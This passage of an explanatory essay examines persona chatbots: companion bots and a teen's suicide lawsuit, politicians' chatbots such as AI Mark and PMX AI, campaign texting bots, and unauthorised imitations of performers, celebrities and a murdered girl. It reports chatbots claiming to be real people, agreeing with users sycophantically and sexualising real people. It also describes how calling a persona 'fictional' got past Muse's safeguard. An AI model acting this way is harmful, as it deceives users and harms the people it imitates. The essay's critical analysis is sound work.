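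In a 2025 experiment, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so this result doesn't show that heavier use caused these differences. People who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Every group used the chatbot, so the experiment also couldn't compare users with non-users.

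Both experiments studied adults, and neither used fictional characters. Researchers would need to follow a large group of teenagers for months, including some who had not yet started using the chatbots, to learn whether such characters help or harm them. An experiment could ask existing users to stop for a few weeks, though some would lose a source of comfort.

Blake and colleagues found "comfort bots" for exam nerves, break-ups, period pain and moving house, often based on a character the user already loved. Some young users credited the site with improving their writing, and one had turned a role-play into a story three books long. In a survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 39% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills from those conversations in real life. Neither these reports nor those of guilt and addiction have been independently checked, so it would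 be inconsistent to believe only one kind.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.ai chatbot that spoke as Daenerys Targaryen. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026) describes the case as one of the first US cases to accuse an AI company of failing to protect children from psychological harm.

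Garcia alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that it had engaged him in sexualised conversations and encouraged him shortly before his death. According to Fortune (2026), the claims in her case and similar ones included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, which makes manufacturers responsible for defective goods. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had hired them and paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology.

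Character.ai said it was heartbroken by the death, offered condolences to the family and announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. In court it argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed. She had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so her ruling didn't establish whether they were.

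In January 2026, before the case reached trial, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the lawsuit. They had 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, KION reported. They didn't disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings.

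No court has therefore decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. Suicide usually has several causes, and according to JURIST, he had been struggling with his mental health. Even a verdict for his mother would have settled only whether the defendants were legally responsible for one death, not how often characters harm the people who talk to them or whether they also prevent some deaths. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no control group, so it can't establish a benefit.

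### Does it help to know that the character is invented?

Accounts differ on whether Setzer understood that the Daenerys chatbot wasn't real. The lawsuit alleged that he, like many children his age, wasn't mature enough to understand this. Kevin Roose, who reported on the case for *The New York Times* in October 2024, wrote that Setzer knew he wasn't talking to a real person and became attached anyway.

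Experiments with printed fiction also suggest that knowing a story is fiction may not offer much protection against its errors. In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave students short stories that contained factual errors. The students later repeated some of the errors when answering general-knowledge questions, even if they had been warned that the stories might contain mistakes. They repeated fewer when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, which suggests that actively checking for errors helps more than just knowing that a story is fiction. A user absorbed in a scene with Daenerys is unlikely to check what she says.

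Feelings seem to depend even less on belief. People cry at films without thinking that anyone has died, and some of the young users in Blake and colleagues' study sought out sad characters to make themselves cry. The Reddit user who felt guilty about a crush at school was in a similar position, but a chatbot conversation has no set ending, unlike a film, and the character may complain when the user leaves.

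Knowing that a character is invented protects users from some mistakes. Allan Brooks believed in his mathematics because he thought that he and ChatGPT were doing real research. If he had asked a character in a science-fiction story to help him save the world, he would have had less reason to call anyone about the results. Roine and colleagues observe that in most of their cases the users didn't think they were role-playing. Their examples therefore suggest that forgetting a conversation is fiction is dangerous, but provide little evidence about people who remember that it is.

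Parts of a conversation with a fictional character can be real. If a user tells a vampire character that she plans to stop eating, and it praises her discipline, her plan and the encouragement are real. A user can also follow advice from a character called "Psychologist" even if she knows that no psychologist is writing it. Lee and Joseph counted 197 million interactions with that character, one of the ten most used in their data.

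Users' beliefs about the program may matter more than their beliefs about the character. Hardly anyone thinks that Daenerys exists, but users disagree about what is writing her replies. Lee and Joseph cite interviews in which people who sought emotional support from chatbots described them as anything from a kind of diary to a fully conscious being. They also cite research on Replika in which users who saw the AI as more human-like were more deeply attached to it, sometimes to the point of dependence. That link could run either way, since people who are already attached to a chatbot may come to see a mind in it. But a user who thinks that the program misses her has a reason to feel guilty when she logs off, and reminding her that the character is fictional won't remove that reason.

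## What happens when politicians release chatbots of themselves?

When serving politicians have released chatbots of themselves, the chatbots have quickly run into trouble. The British MP Mark Sewards restricted his until it could barely hold a conversation, and Malaysian prime minister Anwar Ibrahim's went offline about a day after launch. American campaigns have sent millions of texts inviting voters to chat with an AI, sometimes one that imitates the candidate, but they have published few results. Most of these politicians agreed to be imitated, but their consent doesn't settle who is responsible for what the chatbots tell people.

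### AI Mark

Sewards writes in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology* that the idea for AI Mark came from Jeremy Smith, who runs a start-up called Neural Voice in Sewards's constituency near Leeds. Smith suggested that constituents would benefit from a version of their MP that was always available. It would work as a clever voicemail, answering questions about policy and casework (constituents' individual problems, such as a housing application) while the office was closed.

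AI Mark ran on GPT-4o mini, the same small model as the Hedy Lamarr chatbot. Its developers gave it Sewards's positions, speeches and usual answers to casework questions. Other software turned callers' speech into text and read out the replies in a clone of his voice. Sewards spent about two hours recording for it, answering questions meant to draw out a range of emotions. He later thought he had sounded too posh and too direct. Some users found AI Mark angry when it couldn't answer them, possibly because the voice made ordinary refusals sound hostile.

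For PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*, a journalist tested AI Mark for an hour on its launch day in August 2025. The chatbot wrote a dating profile for Sewards, who is married with children, and chose him a drag name. Nobody would mistake these for his own views, but its answer about the Iraq war was more misleading. It said Tony Blair's decision to join the war had divided the Labour Party and damaged public trust, although the real Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He told PoliticsHome that the chatbot drew on his policy positions and other answers he had supplied. Many Labour MPs would agree with the answer, which is probably why the model produced it. A constituent who heard it in Sewards's voice would reasonably take it as his opinion.

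AI Mark also contradicted Sewards's voting record on benefits, according to *AI Chatbots should not play a role in our parliamentary democracy*, a Lib Dem Voice opinion piece by a former candidate from a rival party. This is a worse mistake than the one about Iraq, because the correct answer was on the public record.

The makers had set guardrails, or limits on what the chatbot could say. On launch day, AI Mark refused to rank the parties or name a favourite former prime minister, and when asked for Sewards's personal opinion, it often replied that it was only an AI model. Some people spent hours trying to break it. One user in Ukraine tried in long conversations to make it support a repressive regime, but failed.

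Sewards found that AI Mark needed looser guardrails to be useful, but that loosening them even slightly made another dating profile more likely. A rule that blocks unwanted answers without blocking useful ones is hard to write. A tenant who asks about damp may then ask what the MP thinks of the government's housing policy, and then of the prime minister. A guardrail that blocks the last question can easily block the others. After thousands of conversations, Sewards tightened the limits so far that AI Mark responded only to key phrases. It then worked much like ELIZA and the other pattern-matching programs of the last century, and retained little of the persona except the voice.

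AI Mark saved Sewards no time, because he read every transcript in case it had missed something. Constituents did use it to ask about potholes, street lights and housing, but most of its traffic came from social media, so he was also reading the conversations of people who were only trying to break it.

Before these results were known, Sewards and his critics disagreed about whether a chatbot would bring constituents closer to their MP. In the BBC's *MP becomes first to create himself as an AI bot*, Sewards said people could get help at any hour, which would strengthen their connection with his office. Susan Oman, who studies AI and society at the University of Sheffield, warned that constituents might feel less listened to and that older people might not realise they were talking to a machine. Victoria Honeyman, a politics lecturer at the University of Leeds, expected most people to accept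 a chatbot for simple questions, which would free the MP for harder cases, but she thought it could upset people with distressing problems.

Lib Dem Voice objects on more political grounds. People who email their MP expect a person to consider what they wrote, even if the reply is a standard one, and an MP could use a chatbot to deflect complaints the party would prefer not to address. That didn't happen with AI Mark because Sewards read everything, but this is also why the chatbot saved no time. To save time, an MP would have to leave at least some conversations unread, and constituents could no longer be sure that a person had seen their message.

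### PMX AI

Malaysia's version, PMX AI, was far more ambitious. It was meant to help people renew a driving licence, send them a payment link, confirm the payment, and recommend courses and jobs. The chatbot was a project of Anwar's party, PKR, with a national election due by early 2028, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia’s PM is sending an autonomous AI double out to serve citizens*. Its name refers to his position as the country's tenth prime minister. Zetrix AI, a digital services company formerly called MyEG, built it. The developers used Anwar's writings and speeches and his government's policy record, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia PM Anwar to debut an AI double* (2026), and Zetrix said it kept adding his recent remarks.

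Anwar launched the chatbot on WhatsApp on 18 July 2026 with a superhero-themed video. The government services would come in later updates, but he invited Malaysians to send him their views, concerns and aspirations through the avatar, as quoted in SAYS's *You Can Now Chat With PMX AI On WhatsApp. Here’s His Number* (2026). CNA's *Meet PMX.AI* (2026) reports that Zetrix also expected the chatbot to gather "ground sentiment" from voters.

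Users soon posted screenshots, several of which appear in Wong's *PMX AI goes offline a day after launch* (2026). One person had the chatbot write computer code. Another demanded yes-or-no answers to a series of difficult questions, and the chatbot answered no when asked whether people should vote for Anwar again.

A more serious exchange concerned Sabah, a state on Borneo with a constitutional claim to 40% of certain federal revenue. The federal government was appealing against a court ruling on the payments when James Chin, a political scientist, asked PMX AI about the case. At first it defended the appeal so evasively that he called it a "taichi expert". When he suggested that the government respect the ruling and start paying in instalments, PMX AI called this "a fair and practical suggestion" that deserved serious consideration. The prime minister's chatbot had come close to endorsing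 a settlement in a case his government was still fighting, apparently because a user proposed one. Someone in Sabah who saw the screenshot could have concluded that Anwar was open to the idea.

Screenshots are a poor sample of a chatbot's replies, because people share the strangest ones. When Wong tested PMX AI for the technology site SoyaCincau, it explained current policies fairly accurately and made no factual errors on simple questions. It did much better than MyGOV AI, a government chatbot that went offline in 2025 after users found it was producing nonsense.

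In the same test, PMX AI handled complaints less well. It tended to refer people who raised a problem to another ministry or agency, with no clear explanation of whether anyone in the prime minister's office would read a complaint or pass it on. Asked about privacy, it replied that a company called Avatar.inc operated the service and that chatbots usually keep logs, but it couldn't confirm who might read them or how long they were stored. Anwar's invitation encouraged users to believe that they were telling the prime minister's office about their problems, but if someone reported a blocked drain, perhaps nobody would read the message.

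PMX AI went offline on the evening of 19 July. A notice attributed this to system upgrades and said the chatbot would return at eight the next evening, but it did not. On 28 July, Anwar said work on it was still under way (*Work still under way on PMX AI avatar*, The Star, 2026). It was still offline on 21 September, when *Error 404* (Kamarulzaman and Morden, 2026) linked the shutdown to users who had made it respond in unintended ways. Both explanations could be true, since the upgrades may have been meant to stop such replies. No announcement of its return seems to have followed.

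Nobody has disclosed what PMX AI cost or who paid for it. Zetrix declined to comment to Kamarulzaman and Morden, and neither PKR's leaders nor the prime minister's office replied. Zetrix is a major government contractor, with services linked to the immigration and road transport departments. Sum Dek Joe, a policy spokesperson for the political group Bersama, saw nothing inherently wrong with the company building a chatbot for PKR, but thought doing so without disclosing the cost blurred the line between a party and a public office.

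Zetrix has since had larger problems. In early October it sent the government a proposal for settling RM314 million in outstanding remittances (Malaysiakini, *Zetrix AI submits proposed solution to govt on RM314m outstanding remittances*, 2026). Later that month Bersama's co-leader Rafizi demanded that Anwar explain the company's losses and the future of the immigration system (Malaysiakini, *Rafizi demands PM come clean on Zetrix AI losses, immigration system's future*, 2026). The dispute would make it politically awkward to relaunch the chatbot with Zetrix, even though the chatbot isn't part of it.

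### Texting voters in a candidate's voice

In 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic House candidate in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller with its own persona, Ashley, that held a different conversation with each voter (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). In January 2024, a group supporting Dean Phillips, who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination, released Dean.Bot, which spoke as Phillips himself. OpenAI soon suspended the developer's account for breaking its rules on political campaigning. In Britain's general election that July, Neural Voice's chairman, Steve Endacott, stood for Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve", with a chatbot of himself that voters could question, and won 179 votes.

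By 2026, American companies were selling candidate chatbots as a routine service. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes platforms that train bots to sound like candidates and hold thousands of text conversations at once. In almost all cases, a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one such product, IONCandidate, which replies in the candidate's voice using a persona built from their platform, voting record and approved messages. It passes sensitive or complicated exchanges to staff.

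Other campaign bots don't imitate anybody, so they aren't persona chatbots. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used software from a start-up, Convos, to text undecided voters on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The message introduced its sender as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor, as shown in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor's campaign didn't run the bot and said it couldn't control outside groups.

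Even some sceptics of AI used chatbots in their campaigns. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want. His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters, because he thought they would help people feel listened to. He called using them probably the most complicated decision of his campaign (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

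It is unclear how many campaigns did the same. Convos told NPR that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its target of 100 for 2026. Vector Political, another supplier, said clients were reluctant to go public, partly because they didn't know how voters would react. In May the newsletter Anchor Change surveyed 68 campaign professionals and found that 18% were using AI for chatbots or automated replies, while far more used it for research and drafting. A survey of political consultants by their trade association, AAPC (2026), likewise found most AI use was internal.

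The available results come from the companies and groups that ran the texting.

| Who sent the texts | Sent | Replies or conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, with Convos | 1.1 million people | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| Vector Political, first half of 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
| aKillion and Subtext, one Washington-focused campaign | nearly 71,000 texts | about 1,400 | 2% |

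Vector Political also claims that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. A 5% response to 2.5 million texts would be 125,000 replies, several times the number of conversations the company reports. The response rate and the number of conversations could both be right if it texted the same people repeatedly, or if it doesn't count a reply such as "stop" as a conversation.

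The Washington-focused campaign received 115 contributions, about one for every 600 texts. Nearly 14% of the people who engaged became donors. The companies published no comparison with ordinary fundraising texts sent to similar people, so the figures don't show whether the AI helped.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the texts changed votes. Taylor won easily, but she might have done so without the chatbot. The conversations Chen and colleagues tested changed the opinions of about 5% of people for at least five weeks. If the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations had been as effective, the chatbot would have persuaded around 500 people, which could decide a very close race. The real number was probably smaller, because some people who replied will have sent only a word or two.

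Campaigns may value chatbots more for what they learn about voters than for the votes they win. Convos gives its clients details of voters' most common questions and frustrations, its co-founder Tom Carroll told Deseret News (2026). IONCandidate adds each exchange to a file on the individual voter. Someone who tells a candidate's chatbot that she is behind on her rent may think she is asking for help, but the campaign can also use that information to decide what to send her next.

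Campaigns differ in whether they tell voters that they are talking to an AI. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose this in the opening text but doesn't require it, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Andrew Missey, the company's other co-founder, said that some people write more when they know they are texting with an AI. He described this as anecdotal, and his company has an interest in the answer, but if it holds up, campaigns would have little reason to hide the AI. In the Anchor Change survey, only 12% of professionals who used AI for material that voters see always disclosed it, while 31% didn't or hadn't decided. Those figures cover images and emails as well as chatbots, and the respondents were volunteers, so they are a rough guide at best.

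Some of the strongest criticism comes from the texting industry. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters was unethical, although a disclaimer would make it much better. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worried that users could get a chatbot to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both work for competitors of the AI companies, but users did get PMX AI to respond in ways its makers hadn't intended.

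### What voters think of it

Voters disapprove of deceptive AI in campaigns but don't seem to punish the party that uses it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports three 2024 studies of more than 7,600 Americans. It sorts campaign uses of AI into internal operations, outreach to voters, and deception, such as a fake recording of an opponent.

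In one study, 1,199 people read short descriptions of real uses from each category and rated how worrying each use was, whether it broke political norms, and whether it would get more voters involved. People generally disliked AI in campaigns and were especially critical of deception. In an experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some participants read that one of the parties had used AI deceptively. Their opinion of that party didn't fall significantly, whether they supported or opposed it. However, learning about deceptive uses made people more supportive of strict regulation, including a complete ban on developing AI.

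Jungherr and colleagues conclude that parties have little reason to limit their use of AI, since people direct their anger at the technology. But the participants only read about AI and didn't encounter it themselves. A voter may be less forgiving if she discovers that she spent an hour confiding in a chatbot she thought was her senator.

It is also unclear whether people would see a politician's own chatbot as outreach or deception. Answering voters' questions is outreach, but a text that says "I'm running because..." and doesn't mention AI comes close to deception, even if the candidate approved every word. In a May 2026 poll of 1,010 likely voters reported by Anchor Change, 78% said disclosing AI-generated content was very or somewhat important.

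### Who answers for a promise?

Suppose the senator in the earlier example had approved the chatbot herself, and it still told the renter, "I intend to vote for it." She never approved that sentence, so if she votes against the tax, she can blame a malfunction.

The law probably wouldn't help the renter. Courts rarely enforce political promises even when politicians make them in person, so the usual penalty is losing votes. Information about a constituent's own case is different, because the constituent may lose money by relying on it. Lib Dem Voice compares AI Mark to an Air Canada chatbot that told a bereaved passenger he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. No court seems to have decided whether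 the same reasoning applies to an MP's advice service, whose users have bought nothing.

Politicians have a reason to be vague about whether a chatbot speaks for them. In the launch video for PMX AI, a narrator with Anwar's voice called it "a digital extension of myself", but the chatbot told users, "I am not the man himself". The first description attracts people who want to reach the prime minister, and the second helps him disown a bad reply. It was also unclear whom a misled user should complain to, because a party, a contractor, a platform operator and the prime minister's office were all involved.

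A politician who releases a chatbot should probably have to answer for its statements until she publicly corrects them. She can't foresee every reply, just as an employer can't foresee everything a press officer might say. But she put her name on the chatbot because people would treat its words as hers, and she can take it offline. A correction also has to reach the people who were misled, which is difficult when the conversations are private. IONCandidate keeps files on individual voters, which would at least make it possible to find the people it had misled.

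A politician's consent doesn't guarantee that a chatbot is accurate either. In 2024 Bentley Hensel, an independent candidate in Virginia, built a chatbot of his opponent, Congressman Don Beyer, from Beyer's website and public statements, and then debated it (WVTF, *DonBot brings AI to this year's political cycle in Virginia*, 2024). An authorised chatbot would probably rely on much the same material.

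A politician's chatbot can also give different voters different answers. Campaigns have tailored messages to groups of voters for decades. George W. Bush's campaign divided voters into groups as small as several thousand people, and Barack Obama's 2008 campaign into groups of a few hundred, according to Tech Policy Press' *What You Need to Know About Generative AI's Emerging Role*. A chatbot can tailor its answers to each person. Much of this is harmless, since a farmer and a nurse will ask about different parts of the same platform. It becomes deceptive if a senator's chatbot tells a landlord that she opposes a vacancy tax and tells a tenant that she supports it.

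A campaign could do this deliberately, using what it knows about each voter, but it can also happen unintentionally. Language models tend to agree with the user, as PMX AI did about the instalments. A tenant who argues for the tax and a landlord who argues against it may both get sympathetic answers. Human canvassers also tend to agree with the people they talk to, but a chatbot gives both answers in the senator's name, and neither voter sees the other's conversation.

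Outsiders could test for this by posing as landlords and tenants and asking the same question. They would have to ask it many times, because a chatbot may give different answers to the same person by chance. If the chatbot supported the tax in 70 of 100 replies to tenants and 40 of 100 replies to landlords, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A campaign could run the same test before launch, or have the chatbot answer questions about the candidate's positions only in wording that she has approved and published. Restricting the wording would prevent most contradictions, but the chatbot would then be close to the final version of AI Mark.

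Having staff read every conversation, as Sewards did, would catch more mistakes but is expensive. Reading the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin at two minutes each would have taken about 330 hours. Because the conversations took place in less than three weeks, the campaign would have needed nearly three full-time readers, who would usually have found a false promise only after the voter had read it.

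## What harm is done when someone is imitated without consent?

Mark Sewards could tighten AI Mark's limits when it embarrassed him, and the makers of PMX AI could take it offline. People imitated by strangers have no such control, and many never learn that the chatbot exists. The imitation can spread false beliefs about what they think, use their identity in sexual or degrading ways, deceive the people who talk to it, or make the public doubt genuine statements. These harms affect different people, and some can occur even if no one is fooled.

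| Harm | Who suffers | Does someone have to be fooled? |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about what the person thinks | The person imitated, and anyone who acts on the belief | Usually, though a reputation can suffer even when people suspect a fake |
| Sexual or degrading use of an identity | The person imitated, or their family if they are dead | No |
| Deception of the user | Mainly the user | Yes, about who or what is answering |
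| Doubt about genuine statements | Honest speakers, and everyone who relies on evidence of what people said | No, people only have to know that good fakes exist |

### A performer tests her own double

Fans had told Vanniall, an adult performer based in New York, that they practised talking to her with chatbots. In autumn 2026 she tested whether Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, would play her. She posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting Vanniall at a convention (Cole, 2026, *'No One Is Like This'*).

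Muse agreed to stay in character as Vanniall. She then told it that its version of her shouldn't say no to anything, and it refused. She explained that this was an adult convention and suggested that Muse look up what she would normally agree to. It refused again, replying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But it was willing to create a "fictional" woman identical to her, and the role-play became sexually explicit.

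One scene resembled something that had happened to Vanniall at a convention, where a drunk fan gripped her and started pulling her towards the bathrooms. He let go only when she mentioned calling security. She wanted to see what Muse would tell a user who behaved like that. Muse's imitation of her said yes to every advance and escalated. Cole (2026) writes in *'Way more terrifying than I expected'* that she tried the same thing with a chatbot of herself and also found it disturbing.

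Both women were looking for failures, so their tests don't measure how often Muse's users do this. But the safeguard was weak, since calling the character fictional was enough to get around it.

Meta defended Muse's sexual conversations in October, after WIRED reported on them. According to *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026), a spokesman said that adults could choose such conversations and that the company didn't block what he called lawful adult behaviour. This defence covers the user's consent, but not the consent of a real person whom Muse is playing. Muse's terms prohibit violations of other people's privacy and intimate images made without consent, but the ban on images doesn't clearly apply to a written scene.

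Vanniall is harmed even though a fan who rehearses with Muse knows that he isn't talking to her, because he is using her name and manner for sex with a copy of her that never refuses. He may also come to expect that Vanniall herself won't refuse. Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of rehearsal changes how fans behave.

### Taylor Swift, labelled as a parody

In 2025, users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could flirt with dozens of chatbots that imitated stars such as Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway without their permission, according to Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Users made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee made at least three, including two of Swift. Users interacted more than 10 million times with the employee's chatbots, some of which were invented characters.

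During several weeks of testing by reporters, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real stars and routinely made sexual advances. The employee's Swift chatbots invited a tester to the singer's home in Nashville. When testers asked for intimate pictures, chatbots of adult stars produced photorealistic images of the stars in lingerie or in the bath. Other chatbots imitated child actors.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said its tools should not have made intimate images of the adults or any pictures of the children, and blamed poor enforcement of the company's rules. Those rules also banned "direct impersonation", but Stone said celebrity characters were acceptable if Meta had labelled them as parodies, which it had not done for some of them. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots, including some with the label, shortly before the article appeared. Stone declined to comment on the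 removals.

A chatbot that deceives users into thinking it is a real person can put that person in danger. A parody label does little good if the chatbot insists that it is Taylor Swift, and a user who believes the chatbot may go looking for her. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that stalkers were already a serious security problem for stars, and that a chatbot using a star's image and words could make it worse.

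Users can also be harmed. A 76-year-old New Jersey man named Wongbandue, who had cognitive problems, set out to meet a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". He fell on the way and died three days later. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* reports that the chatbot had insisted it was real and had repeatedly invited him to a specific address. Billie was a variant of a persona that Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. But Wongbandue believed that a woman was waiting for him, and a wholly invented character could have misled him in the same way, so better protection for celebrities would not have helped him.

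Even someone who agrees to an imitation may object to how people use it. Meta had licensed several actors' voices for its chatbots, and in 2025 The Wall Street Journal's testers got some chatbots with these voices to engage in sexual or romantic role-play. One spoke as Princess Anna, Kristen Bell's character in Disney's *Frozen*. TechSpot reports that Disney said it had never authorised this and demanded that Meta stop. Meta called the testing "manipulative and unrepresentative", but then blocked sexual role-play on accounts registered to minors.

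Film stars have unions, agents and studios to complain for them, while private people usually have to discover an imitation for themselves. In *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, Stan (2026) reports that Meta launched an image generator in July 2026 that let people make pictures from public Instagram accounts by default, and that it withdrew the generator within three days after SAG-AFTRA, a talent agency and several actors protested.

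### A father's Google alert

In October 2024, Drew Crecente received a Google alert about his daughter, Jennifer Ann. Her ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, during her last year of high school. The alert led to a Character.ai chatbot of her. Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that Crecente had never consented to it.

The chatbot's profile showed Jennifer's full name and yearbook photo. NDTV's *Girl murdered in 2006 was revived as AI character, leaving family horrified* reports that its biography called her a video game journalist. Her uncle, Brian Crecente, is a video game journalist, so the description may come from confusing the two. Daily Dot reports that the chatbot received 69 inquiries before it was removed, while the site's most popular characters had more than 20 million. In a letter to the company, Jennifer's father demanded that it block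 any further attempt to recreate her.

The chatbot distressed Jennifer's father regardless of what its users believed or knew about her. Perhaps none of them thought they were talking to Jennifer, and few can have known who she was. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can harm a person who has died, but an imitation can plainly harm the people who loved them.

Private people also leave little for a model to imitate. A chatbot of Taylor Swift can draw on hundreds of interviews, while a chatbot of an unknown teenager will make up nearly everything it says about her. Someone who has a private person's messages can make a much better imitation, as the imitations tested on people's friends showed.

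### What a false statement does to a reputation

Experiments with fake videos are the best evidence of how a false statement affects the person who seems to make it. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, describes a 2020 experiment in which a representative sample of 5,724 Americans saw a news feed. For some, the feed included an invented scandal about the senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as video, audio or text. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, compared with 44% for audio and 42% for text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video lowered opinions of Warren, but not significantly more than the text, the audio or an ordinary attack advertisement did.

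Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a different result in a study of 2,085 people. Fake videos about a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for the politician, but text-only fakes did not. Crudely edited videos were as harmful as AI-generated ones.

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment in which Gillian Murphy and her colleagues asked an undergraduate to fake stories about two politicians, then tested them on 443 people. Of those who read a fake story as text, 6% falsely remembered the event, compared with 14% for audio or video made with free tools and 25% for video made with a paid service. The paid video reduced people's willingness to vote for one of the politicians, Simon Harris, by 23%, and the audio reduced it by 31%.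 The fakes about the other, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting intentions. The percentages are rough because few people saw each story in each format. But the difference between the two politicians suggests that the story mattered at least as much as the technology.

A fake can harm the person it imitates even when viewers doubt that it's real. Michael Hameleers and his colleagues showed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people either a real speech or a fake one. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of both politicians.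 The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, who had the most goodwill to lose, and had mostly faded by the end of the week. Viewers' opinions on the issues didn't change, so the fake Pelosi speech didn't win sympathy for the rioters.

A faked statement may also damage a politician more than their party. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, altered five seconds of a television interview so that a leading Dutch Christian Democrat seemed to joke about the crucifixion. The 278 participants, about half of them Christians, saw either this clip or the original. Those who saw the fake thought significantly less of the politician, but no less of his party overall. Opinions of the party fell only in a small group of viewers whom the joke was likely to offend.

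Sexual deepfakes can harm a politician's electoral support as well as their dignity. In *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, 1,904 Americans saw images of an invented politician in a mock social media feed. Explicit images made participants trust the politician less, rate them as less competent and be less willing to vote for them. Male politicians lost more support than female ones. Participants knew nothing else about these politicians, so a well-known politician might lose less support.

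### From a clip to a conversation

These results apply only partly to chatbots. Most of the fakes showed politicians saying or doing something scandalous, while a chatbot's mistakes are often dull and, as the *Question Time* study showed, easy to miss.

Plausible fakes seem easier to believe than implausible ones, but less damaging. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) tested fakes of a prominent Democrat on 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, and found that plausible fakes were more credible but implausible ones did more harm to the politician's standing. In a separate test by Barari and colleagues, 89% of people correctly rejected a fake video of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% rejected one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about his tax plan. An unauthorised chatbot imitating a senator is therefore more likely to leave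 voters mistaken about her policies than disgusted with her. That still matters to a renter who votes for her because the chatbot said she supports a tax that she actually opposes.

No published experiment seems to have measured how talking to an unauthorised chatbot affects opinions of the person it imitates. The closest evidence comes from the chatbots that spoke as ordinary Democrats or Republicans, which changed where people placed each party even when those people knew they were talking to an AI. Someone who asks a persona chatbot several questions may get the same false position in several replies. This repetition could make the effect larger, since Pelosi's ratings fell further among Americans who saw the fake video twice. But a chatbot that only writes text has no face or voice to make a statement memorable, and Dan found no damage from text alone.

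Corrections will probably work less well for chatbot conversations. Fact-checks reduced or removed the damage in Dan's experiment, but in Hameleers's they made people more certain that the video was fake without restoring their opinions of the politicians. The researchers in both experiments knew which false claim to correct, whereas a fact-checker who can't see a private chat doesn't know what the chatbot said.

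A false portrayal can also flatter the person being imitated. The chatbot that portrayed Heinrich Himmler as regretting his crimes improved his reputation, if anything, but it wronged his victims' families and any pupil who believed it.

### Doubting what is genuine

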